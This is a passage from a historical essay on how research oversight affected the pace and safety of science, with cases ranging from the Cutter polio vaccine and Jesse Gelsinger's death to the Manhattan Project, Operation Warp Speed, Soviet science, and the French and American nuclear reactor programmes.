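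Hurrying the licence saved a few weeks at most. On 8 May the government stopped all polio vaccination while it inspected the manufacturers, and it began releasing vaccine again in the middle of the month. The halt took about as long as a careful review of the factories would have. A longer meeting would have made a difference only if the advisers had asked about the failed lots. The hurry was understandable, though, because polio struck mainly in summer and the United States had had about 38,000 cases the year before.

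Vaccination recovered quickly. Reported polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1956 and 5,500 in 1957. In the break-even example, avoiding a halt this short would justify only a very brief review if lost time were the only harm. The halt was short because investigators found the cause within weeks, most of the bad vaccine came from one company, and parents feared polio more than the vaccine.

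Cutter may have had a longer-lasting effect on which vaccine people used. Roos argues that the incident helped Albert Sabin's rival vaccine, which contained a weakened live virus and replaced Salk's in the United States during the 1960s. Sabin's was also cheaper and easier to give, so it might have replaced Salk's anyway. It paralysed a few Americans each year, and in 2000 the country went back to a killed vaccine.

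### Jesse Gelsinger and the lost decade

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors were using a modified cold virus to carry a working gene into the liver. Distillations reports that he was the 18th person to receive the virus and that earlier patients had flu-like symptoms. Gelsinger had a violent immune reaction, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

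The NIH committee that grew out of the recombinant DNA controversy had discussed the trial in public, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it, and hospital ethics boards had approved it. But the researchers broke the rules they had agreed to. Gelsinger's ammonia level was above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. The team had not promptly reported liver damage in earlier patients that should have paused the trial. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of a similar virus.

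Obeying the rules would probably have delayed the team by weeks or months, but it is less certain that doing so would have saved Gelsinger. "We don't know what the impact of these deviations are," an FDA official said at the time, according to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade*.

That article's title states the usual view of what followed. Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle* that the FDA suspended all eight trials at the Pennsylvania institute in January 2000. Investors and public funders also became wary. In Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*, the researcher Richard Jude Samulski recalls telling people in the mid-2000s that he worked on "biological nanoparticles".

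Judged by the number of new trials, the effect looks milder. A worldwide register kept by the *Journal of Gene Medicine* lists about 70 newly approved trials in 1998, a little under 120 in 1999 and about 95 in 2000. For most of the following decade the number stayed between 80 and 120 a year. So the rapid growth of the 1990s ended, but researchers kept starting trials at about the late-1990s rate. The register counts small trials the same as large ones, so it can't show whether trials shrank or had their budgets cut. Most of the trials were also for cancer, and research on inherited diseases like Gelsinger's may have been set back more.

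It is also doubtful that one death caused the stall. James Wilson, who directed the institute, said in *Scientific American*'s *Tribulations of a Trial* that the death "clearly was a precipitating event" but that the field was heading for trouble anyway. He had an obvious interest in believing this, but good evidence supports him. In 1995, four years before the death, an expert panel told the NIH that no gene therapy trial had clearly shown that the treatment worked, and advised more basic research.

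The Scientist's *Gene Therapy's Fall and Rise (Again)* describes how two children in a trial for an immune disorder later developed leukaemia, in 2002 and 2003, and how immune reactions stopped a promising haemophilia trial. A different kind of virus had caused the leukaemia by inserting itself near a gene involved in cancer, so perfect compliance in Pennsylvania would not have prevented it.

Researchers spent some of the lost decade making better tools. By the time Scientific American interviewed him, Wilson's laboratory had identified 120 new adeno-associated viruses, which can carry genes with less risk of provoking the immune system, and sent them to 700 researchers. One of these viruses is the basis of Zolgensma, a treatment for a fatal muscle-wasting disease that the FDA approved in 2019. The field probably lost a year or two of growth and a good deal of money because of the death,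 but the trial counts don't support a loss of ten years.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child with edited genes was born the next year. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5*, which HIV usually needs to enter cells. The children's fathers had HIV.

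Since 2003, China's health ministry had forbidden fertility clinics to alter the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy, but the penalties were weak. Investigators from Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and had sent other men to take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese clinics could not treat men with HIV. He had also taken leave from his university. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none spoke out publicly. Inspections or a report from a colleague might have stopped him, but a stricter ethics committee could not have if he never sought its approval.

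Evading review let He be first, but he learned little of medical value. Doctors could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and at least one twin seemed to have both edited and unedited cells. No scientific journal published the work.

In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. In 2024 its science ministry issued ethical guidelines that ruled out clinical use.

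The effect on pace depends on the kind of editing. Work on editing embryos for pregnancy slowed sharply, probably because of He Jiankui, who had been trying to lead the field. In 2017 the American national academies had said that trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, but four months after He's announcement, scientists from seven countries called for a moratorium. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to try, but he did not go ahead. By the end of 2025 nobody had publicly reported another birth from an edited embryo.

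Researchers continued to edit the cells of existing patients, who cannot pass the changes to their children. The first patient in a trial of Casgevy, a treatment for inherited blood disorders, received edited cells in February 2019, three months after the announcement. Britain approved the treatment in November 2023. Gelsinger's death had set back gene therapy more widely, probably because other trials used similar viruses and carried the same danger. In this case, regulators could easily distinguish treating a sick adult from altering an embryo.

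### Barry Marshall and the experiments nobody remembers

All four cases, like thalidomide, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, are famous because something went wrong. People tend to remember a reckless experiment as brave if it turned out well.

In 1984 Barry Marshall, a young doctor in Perth, Australia, drank a broth of the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. He and the pathologist Robin Warren suspected that it caused stomach inflammation and ulcers, which most doctors blamed on acid and stress. Marshall had tried and failed to infect piglets. He didn't ask his hospital's ethics committee, because he expected it to refuse, and he told his wife only afterwards. Within days he was vomiting, and a biopsy on the tenth day showed bacteria and inflammation in his stomach. He recovered, and he and Warren won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

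Marshall may have saved some months by skipping review, but ulcer patients gained much less time. He had shown that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, but he had not developed an ulcer. Doctors still needed trials showing that antibiotics stopped ulcers from coming back, and an NIH panel did not recommend antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection until 1994.

He was also lucky. Arthur Morris, a much less well-known doctor in New Zealand, repeated the experiment on himself a few years later and took about three years to get rid of the infection. Allen Weisse, an American cardiologist, counted 465 recorded cases of doctors and scientists experimenting on themselves and found eight deaths. That is less than 2%, but the true rate could be higher or lower, since people are more likely to record successes and deaths than experiments with no notable result.

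Public attention to the radiation experiments was a poor guide to how much harm was done. ACHRE identified about 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974, and most were tracer studies that probably injured no one. The 18 plutonium injections attracted the most attention, although ACHRE couldn't show that they had made anyone ill. At least several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer after the government failed to require better ventilation in the mines. A list of dangerous experiments might easily leave the miners out because they were doing an ordinary job.

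A list of accidents also lacks a comparison group. Suppose that 80% of serious accidents happened under weak oversight. If 80% of all experiments were also done under weak oversight, the accident rate would be the same under weak and strong oversight. In the 1940s, doctors often experimented on patients without asking them, so almost any accident from that time would count as a failure of oversight.

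Investigators also look hardest for broken rules after somebody has died. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked other researchers using the same type of virus for any reports they had missed. It ended up with 691 reports of serious medical problems, many caused by the patients' own illnesses. The researchers had sent only 39 of the reports promptly, as the rules required. Researchers evidently often broke this rule in trials that never made the news, so finding a breach in the Pennsylvania trial doesn't prove that the breach caused the death.

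A fair sample would start from a list made before the results were known, such as every gene therapy trial registered in the 1990s. Researchers would grade the oversight of each trial from documents written before it began, without knowing how it ended. They would then record injuries and the time taken to reach a usable result, and follow patients long enough to detect slow harms such as cancer. They would also need the files of ethics committees, because a register of trials leaves out the projects that reviewers stopped.

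If serious accidents happened in 2% of weakly supervised projects and 1% of well-supervised ones, researchers would need about 2,300 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Regulators worldwide approved only about 500 gene therapy trials in the 1990s. Researchers could instead count lesser harms, such as side effects that needed treatment, which are common enough to compare. But strict oversight makes people report more side effects, so the better-supervised trials might look more dangerous than they were.

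## Crash programmes and central planning of science

The plutonium injections were a side project of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. A crash programme like this is the strongest form of directing oversight, in which a government chooses one goal, sets a date and pays whatever it takes.

### The Manhattan Project

The government's first attempt to direct the research was slow. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him about a possible German bomb. The committee's first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official Department of Energy history, attributes the later increase in pace to a British report of July 1941, which estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the new Office of Scientific Research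 and Development (OSRD), took the findings to Roosevelt that October. Roosevelt told him to find out quickly whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but he alone would decide whether to produce one. Below the president, responsibility for policy lay with Bush, the chemist James Conant, the vice president, the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff.

The main obstacle was producing the explosive. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a fast chain reaction, and no chemical process can separate it from the rest. By May 1942 Bush's scientists had three ways of sorting the atoms by weight. They could push uranium gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion), spin it in a centrifuge, or bend a beam of charged atoms with magnets. A fourth method avoided separation by using a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The scientists couldn't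 tell which method was most promising, so on 23 May they recommended preparing all four for full production at once.

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge in September 1942. In November he and his colleagues dropped the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking its parts, and moved the other three methods to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building plants to make plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first chain reaction the next day. Roosevelt approved the whole programme on 28 December, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico two and a half years later, on 16 July 1945.

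The case for pursuing several methods at once rests partly on probability. Suppose each of three methods had a 40% chance of working in time. Pursuing one gives a 40% chance of a bomb, and pursuing all three gives 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, provided the methods don't fail for the same reasons. In practice, the magnets in the first electromagnetic plant shorted out within weeks, and gaseous diffusion still had no satisfactory barrier in early 1944. Groves eventually combined the uranium methods, feeding slightly enriched material from one plant into another. The British report had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the alternatives, so a director who followed the best advice of 1941 might well have had no bomb in 1945.

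Some of the feed material came from a method that the project's leaders had rejected. Liquid thermal diffusion separates uranium between a hot pipe and a cold one, and Bush and Conant had decided in 1942 that it would take too long. The navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme, kept funding the physicist Philip Abelson's work on it. In 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using the method, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running with 21 times as many columns as Abelson's. The plant probably saved only a week or so, but it did so because the navy had funded the method independently, and Szilard's fictional foundation lacked that kind of independent funder.

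The hurry was expensive. Bush had told Roosevelt in 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million, and the final bill was about $2 billion. The hurry also led to some risky decisions. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, put Fermi's experimental reactor under the stands of a university sports ground without telling Groves. When Groves found out, he and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that it was safe, then let the work continue. An explosion at Abelson's pilot plant killed two men in September 1944, and radiation accidents at Los Alamos killed two physicists in 1945 and 1946. Four deaths is a small number for a project with about 120,000 workers, but that count leaves out ordinary construction deaths and slow harms such as cancer.

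### What Congress knew

At the end of 1942 Bush advised Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, adds that Bush doubted a committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. Officials therefore used money that Congress had voted for other military purposes. By 1944 they needed more than they could divert, so they briefed a few leaders of Congress, who put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the journalist Catie Edmondson says that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for. She searched the debates on the bill and found nobody asking about it.

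By early 1945 there was "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress, according to *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Patterson, the under secretary of war, told legislators that he didn't know the nature of the project himself. The army had already refused to let Senator Harry Truman's committee on wartime spending visit the plutonium works. Patterson had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several other questions. Albert Engel, a congressman who looked for military waste, was now threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed to satisfy him for the time being with a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads.

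The project therefore combined strong direction with weak political scrutiny, although an elected president had approved it. Gosling thinks secrecy was an overwhelming advantage, because Groves could decide without worrying about ordinary politics. It certainly saved him time in hearings, and a committee might have hesitated over three unproven plants. But the leaders who learned the secret gave him the money. Engel eventually visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with a few colleagues, and according to Groves they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more. Edmondson warns that Groves's stories should be treated with some scepticism. Nobody has shown that better-informed legislators would have delayed the bomb.

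Secrecy also worked better against Congress than against outsiders. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) takes its count of leak investigations from the project's official history. Soviet spies at Los Alamos sent Moscow detailed descriptions of the plutonium bomb, so Stalin's officials knew far more about it than most American senators did.

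### The wider wartime effort

People who want government to solve a problem quickly often call for a new Manhattan Project. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who make this call tend to overlook the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which began the bomb project and also ran a much broader research effort. The OSRD spent about half a billion dollars, roughly a quarter of what the bomb cost, and signed more than 2,200 contracts with universities and companies for work on problems including radar, malaria drugs and the mass production of penicillin.

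In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), Gross and Sampat used data on every invention the OSRD funded to compare changes in patenting between the places and fields that received a lot of its money and those that received little. Patenting grew more in the heavily funded places, which also gained more high-tech businesses and jobs, and these effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the fields the OSRD had chosen. Gross and Sampat think the growth was self-reinforcing, because researchers and companies settled near others in the same field.

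This is much better evidence than a single success story, because it includes contracts that came to nothing. But many of the same places also received military contracts during the Cold War, so it is hard to separate the effects of the wartime contracts from those of the later ones. Comparing places also measures only their relative growth. If an engineer left Ohio for a radar company in Massachusetts, the gap between the two states would widen even if the country as a whole invented no more.

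The US government also restricted inventors while it directed wartime research. In July 1940 Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. Inventors could not appeal, and from 1941 they faced up to two years in prison for disobeying. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts more than 11,000 of these orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share reached a quarter to a third between 1942 and 1944.

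The government lifted nearly all the secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, which created something close to a natural experiment. An invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months, for reasons unrelated to its quality. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and used later citations to measure how much other inventors built on them. Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract a citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the missing citations were from patents filed three or four years after the original, so secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but not to have suppressed the ideas permanently.

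The OSRD's own contractors suffered no such loss, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret work. Other firms, especially small ones, tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and this lasted until at least 1960. They may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross also searched DuPont's product catalogues for new chemical terms. Terms that first appeared in secret patents were almost absent from the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 they were about as common as the other new terms.

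The orders did keep sensitive technology out of print, as intended. New words from the titles of secret patents did not become more common in books until 1945. But the orders also slowed the spread of many of the same technologies that the OSRD was paying to speed up.

### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, the first of them by January 2021. The health and defence departments ran the programme jointly and had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They backed six vaccines that used three different technologies, so that a flaw in one technology would not make the whole programme fail.

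GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, explains how vaccine companies saved time. Developers usually finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next. These companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and did some animal studies alongside human trials. Every company still did a first safety test on a small group before starting a trial with thousands of people.

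They also began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked, sometimes with the government bearing the financial risk. Suppose a company makes $200 million worth of doses during a trial that has an even chance of success. It wastes $100 million on average, but if the trial succeeds, the doses are ready on the day of approval. A government losing thousands of citizens a week has good reason to take that risk, even if a company that earns only the price of each dose might not.

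US regulators authorised the first two COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, about eleven months after research began and seven months after Operation Warp Speed started. Each was about 95% effective in its trial. Regulators later authorised a third vaccine, and a fourth in 2022. Production went less well. By the end of January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the target. Factories that had once received supplies within a week were waiting up to 12 weeks for them. The programme's money and overlapping trials sped up the development of vaccines more than their use.

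The programme was only partly responsible for the eleven months. The first human trials began in March, two months before the programme launched. Pfizer, which sold the first vaccine to win authorisation, took no American government money for development, though it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Its German partner, BioNTech, had a grant from its own government.

All the companies also drew on older research, and some reused data from earlier vaccines based on the same technology. The biochemist Katalin Karikó and the immunologist Drew Weissman had reported in 2005 how to alter messenger RNA so that it provoked less inflammation. Karikó had struggled for years to win grants for this work, as Polanyi and Szilard might have predicted. Scientists studying MERS at the government's Vaccine Research Center had worked out with university colleagues how to hold a coronavirus's spike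 protein in the right shape for a vaccine. Without these discoveries, the $13 billion programme might have taken a year or two longer to produce a vaccine.

Russia moved faster and took more risk, registering its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after tests on 76 people and before the main trial had begun. The vaccine later appeared to work well, but by the start of July 2021 only about one Russian in six had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans. Russians had other reasons to distrust their government, but the hasty approval probably added to that distrust.

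### The Soviet record

The Soviet Union directed nearly all its science from the centre, with some very good results and some very bad ones. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the science. The first Soviet bomb exploded four years later, on 29 August 1949. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb, but Soviet scientists still had to build the reactors and check the stolen designs themselves.

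Speed endangered workers and neighbours. The plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, from which villagers drew their water. In September 1957 a waste tank at the plant exploded and contaminated a large area. The government concealed the accident for three decades.

Five days after that explosion, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, had been developing the R-7 missile to carry a nuclear warhead to America. The state had also approved a large scientific satellite, but it was running late, so Korolev persuaded officials to let him send up a simple metal sphere with a radio transmitter first. The R-7 failed on its first flight in May 1957, first succeeded in August, and put Sputnik into orbit on 4 October.

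Soviet genetics suffered the opposite fate. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, promised to improve harvests quickly and taught that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed him and died in prison in 1943. In August 1948 Lysenko announced at a conference that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, which Stalin had edited himself. Universities then dismissed geneticists, and teaching and research in the subject largely stopped. Some geneticists later found shelter in institutes run by physicists. Lysenko kept his influence until 1964, so Soviet biologists missed much of the period when others discovered the structure of DNA and worked out most of the genetic code.

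The ban clearly slowed discovery, but its effect on harvests is harder to estimate because Soviet farming had many other problems, including collective farms that gave people little reason to work hard.

The Soviet government nearly suppressed physics too. In early 1949 officials were preparing a conference to denounce relativity and quantum mechanics as philosophically unsound, but cancelled it shortly before it opened. The usual explanation is that Kurchatov told Beria the bomb depended on both theories. If so, the government spared physics because it needed the bomb, within eight months of crushing another science.

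In computing, the planners chose to imitate IBM. By the mid-1960s Soviet engineers had designed some good machines, such as Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, but the various models couldn't run each other's programs. Between 1967 and 1969 the government decided, over the objections of Lebedev and others, to build a single family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. It hoped to use IBM's enormous stock of software. The first machines appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the next generation.

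The decision probably helped the use of computers, since factories and ministries got thousands of compatible machines. It also took engineers away from original designs and committed the country to catching up with a company that kept improving its computers. Copying had worked for the bomb because the copy exploded as well as the original, but a computer may be out of date by the time it has been copied and manufactured. Soviet designs might have fallen behind anyway, because the country's electronic components were poor.

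### Conditions for success

Outsiders could check whether the successful programmes had met their goals. Amateur radio operators around the world heard Sputnik's signal, and a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers measured how well a vaccine worked. Lysenko's harvest results were easier to fake, because he collected much of his evidence by sending questionnaires to farms, whose managers had a strong incentive to report good results.

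Rival approaches also helped. In 1955 American officials chose the navy's Vanguard rocket over an army proposal to launch the country's first satellite. Vanguard blew up on the launch pad in December 1957. The army's team, which had kept its hardware, put a satellite in orbit eight weeks later. But someone has to be able to choose between rivals, as Groves could, and quickly. The Soviet Moon programme divided its money among quarrelling design bureaus and settled on a plan years later than the Americans. Its giant rocket, the N1, failed on all four launches.

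People in a crash programme also need to be able to report bad news. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium from reactors would explode too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned. Oppenheimer abandoned the design in July and reorganised the laboratory around a harder one, implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. In October 1960, by contrast, a Soviet marshal wanted a new missile to fly before a national holiday, so he had crews repair it on the pad while it was full of fuel. It exploded and killed dozens of people, including him.

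These conditions fit the cases, but a historian who already knows which programmes succeeded can easily find something they had in common. The last condition, freedom to report failure, fits Beria's programme poorly, because its scientists worked in fear of punishment and still succeeded. They may have needed that freedom less because they already knew from stolen designs what would work.

### The programmes people forget

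Politicians who call for a new Manhattan Project rarely mention the nuclear-powered bomber that the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build between 1946 and 1961. No plane ever flew on nuclear power. Suppose governments start 20 crash programmes and four succeed. If people remember all four successes but only two of the 16 failures, crash programmes will seem to work two-thirds of the time instead of one-fifth.

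Gosling notes that France, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all researched fission during the Second World War, but only the American effort produced a weapon before the war ended. Most of the others are poor examples of failed crash programmes, because France fell to the German army, Britain lacked the resources, and Germany never settled on a coherent strategy. They show that a government needs a great deal of spare money and industry to run such a programme, but they are little evidence of how often a fully funded one fails.

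The swine flu vaccine of 1976 is a fairer comparison with Operation Warp Speed. After an outbreak at an army base, President Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country. It had a clear goal and several manufacturers, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine within about ten weeks. But the expected pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign in December after reports of a rare form of paralysis. The vaccine seems to have caused it in roughly one in 100,000 recipients. The programme was fast but failed because its directors had misjudged the threat.

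A programme can also meet every condition and still fail because the science is too hard. In May 1997 President Clinton set the goal of an HIV vaccine within ten years. The goal was easy to check, several groups tried different approaches, and researchers reported their failures openly. In September 2007, four months after the deadline, the drug company Merck stopped a large trial because its vaccine didn't work. However, the government had founded the Vaccine Research Center to pursue Clinton's goal, and scientists there later did the work on coronavirus spike proteins that helped make Operation Warp Speed possible.

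## Comparisons between countries, from imperial China to nuclear power

A government that can order a crash programme can also end it. The standard example is Ming China's fleet. Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven voyages across the Indian Ocean, with up to 27,000 men and some of the largest wooden ships ever built, and reached East Africa. The court then sent no more expeditions and let the ships rot, and nobody else in China had the authority to continue the voyages.

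Christopher Columbus, by contrast, could seek backing from several rulers. The king of Portugal turned him down, and Columbus's brother looked for backers in England and France. Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain also refused at first, but agreed in 1492. If one emperor had ruled Europe, a single refusal could have ended the plan.

### Rival states and single rulers

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that European thinkers competed in a market for ideas that no ruler controlled. In an essay for VoxEU, he writes that authorities who suppressed original thought lost their smartest citizens to other countries. Writers could also publish abroad. The Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his work, but a Dutch firm printed his next book in Leiden in 1638. Mokyr adds that rivalry between countries pushed governments to adopt new technology, and gives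 Peter the Great's reforms in Russia and the American panic over Sputnik as examples.

Political division alone wasn't enough, since India and the Middle East were often divided too. Mokyr thinks Europe was unusual in combining many states with one community of scholars, who wrote to each other and read the same books across borders, so a philosopher could flee a ruler and keep an audience. China had a shared written language, but in Mokyr's view it lacked "a competitive market in which new ideas were tested". The economics blogger DBx quotes this remark in *Quotation of the Day* (2023) and concludes that any industrial policy would make the United States more like ancient China. That goes further than Mokyr's argument supports, because an American subsidy leaves laboratories in Europe and Asia free to pursue other ideas.

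In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe was fortunate that no empire on Rome's scale ever arose there again. Europe was divided by more than national borders. In a passage that Heller quotes in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, Scheidel also lists the divisions between church and state, rulers and lords, and cities and magnates.

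Suppose each ruler has a 70% chance of rejecting a good idea. Under a single ruler, the idea has a 30% chance of being accepted. With five rulers who decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). Dangerous ideas also become more likely to find a willing ruler. If each ruler has only a 5% chance of allowing a reckless experiment, the chance that at least one of the five allows it is about 23%. Rivalry between states should therefore make technology advance faster and cause more accidents, as in the first popular claim about weak oversight.

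The Ming voyages are a weaker example than they first appear. The fleet mostly followed known trade routes and was meant to display the emperor's power and bring back tribute. It was expensive, and the dynasty had a dangerous northern frontier to defend. The central government that ended the voyages had also paid for the ships, so a divided China might never have had such a fleet. Private merchants kept sailing, often illegally, and the government legalised much of their trade in 1567.

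Inventors evidently also made rapid discoveries under unified dynasties, at least for long periods. Chinese craftsmen developed paper under the Han and woodblock printing under the Tang, and Tang alchemists discovered gunpowder. Under the Song, who ruled from 960 to 1279, craftsmen made movable type and sailors began to steer by compass. The Song had powerful rivals to the north and needed better weapons, so Scheidel's supporters can attribute Song inventions to competition, but this doesn't explain the earlier ones.

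### Coal, colonies and war

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz explained Europe's lead differently. He argued that the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, was about as prosperous as England until well into the eighteenth century, and that both were running short of land for food, fibre and fuel. Britain had coal near its workshops and ports, while most of China's coal lay far from the delta. British mines also kept flooding, which gave their owners a use for early steam engines despite the enormous amounts of fuel they burned. The Americas supplied cotton, sugar and timber, and enslaved people produced much of the cotton and sugar. Pomeranz calculated that replacing Britain's American cotton with wool in 1830 would have taken about 23 million acres of pasture, more than the area of Ireland.

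Later estimates of incomes suggest that the Yangzi delta had fallen behind by about 1700, which weakens Pomeranz's argument about timing. Coal also better explains why people used steam engines than how they invented them. The engine drew on experiments with air pressure in several countries, and one contributor, Denis Papin, was a French Protestant working abroad. Mokyr may therefore be more right about invention and Pomeranz about use. Their explanations also overlap, because European states won their colonies by competing with each other.

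Political division could also have helped technology in ways that didn't depend on rulers banning or protecting ideas. R. Bin Wong, writing for History News Network, attributes both China's early prosperity and Europe's early industry to differences in political scale. He and Jean-Laurent Rosenthal argue in their book that frequent wars drove European manufacturers into walled cities, where high wages made machines worth buying. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng propose that unity gave China lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime but left it more fragile when invaders came. If either account is right, Europe gained from the side effects of war, and its freedom from a single overseer mattered less.

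Timing is a problem for all these arguments. A review in Reason raises the question of why Europe took so long to pull ahead if many centres of power are the key to innovation. Europe had been divided for well over a thousand years before it industrialised. There are also very few cases to compare, and, as Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) points out, different regions' paths to modernity were never isolated from one another. Europeans used Chinese paper, gunpowder and compasses, so Europe isn't a clean test of what a divided continent can do by itself.

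### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the country then deliberately went back to the sword, partly because samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a nobleman. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, licensed gunsmiths and ordered fewer guns.

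Historians have since corrected much of this. The shoguns never abolished guns, and regional lords kept their arsenals and schools of gunnery. David Howell showed in a 2009 article that farmers owned guns in large numbers, mainly to drive wild boar and deer from their crops. The guns did stop improving, however, and in 1850 most still used a burning cord to light the powder, as they had in 1600.

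Peace probably explains this better than licensing does. After the shogun's army crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japanese armies had almost nobody to fight for two centuries. The single authority seems to have slowed the technology mainly by removing demand for it, rather than by suppressing an invention people wanted.

### French and American reactors

Nuclear power allows a closer comparison, because the French and American industries built similar reactors in the same years and left records of their costs. In March 1974, a few months after the oil crisis began, the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, announced a huge reactor-building programme. Parliament didn't vote on it. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in large batches from one manufacturer, Framatome, which had licensed a design from the American company Westinghouse. By 1990 nuclear plants supplied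 about three-quarters of France's electricity.

American utilities ordered plants one or two at a time, and the rules often changed during construction. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine each plant's environmental effects itself. The commission, which also had to promote reactors, nearly stopped issuing licences for about 18 months while it changed its procedures. Later disputes could end a project. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island finished it in the mid-1980s after spending nearly $6 billion. But the county government refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close the plant before it had sold any power.

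| | France after 1974 | United States in the 1970s and 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | One state-owned utility | Dozens of utilities, mostly private |
| Designs | A few standard series | Four manufacturers; plants adapted to each site |
| Safety rules | Fairly stable | Frequent changes, often during construction |
| Opponents' powers | Few ways to stop a plant | Hearings, lawsuits, state and local governments |
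| Alternatives | Little domestic oil, gas or coal | Plentiful coal |
| Finance | Borrowing backed by the state | Utilities' own borrowing, often at high interest |

Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s similar reactors routinely took 150 to 200. After adjusting for inflation, the cost rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants. A chart in AEI's edition of the article compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones and shows French costs rising much less.

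### The dispute over costs

Arnulf Grubler found in 2010 that reactor construction costs had risen even in France. He credited the French with making decisions centrally, standardising designs, keeping regulation stable and building quickly. But he estimated that the real cost per kilowatt roughly tripled over the programme, partly because engineers moved to larger reactors and replaced Westinghouse's design with their own. In EDF's figures, which the French national auditors published in 2012, the rise was smaller. The cost nearly doubled between the first pair of reactors, at Fessenheim, and the most expensive pair, at Chooz.

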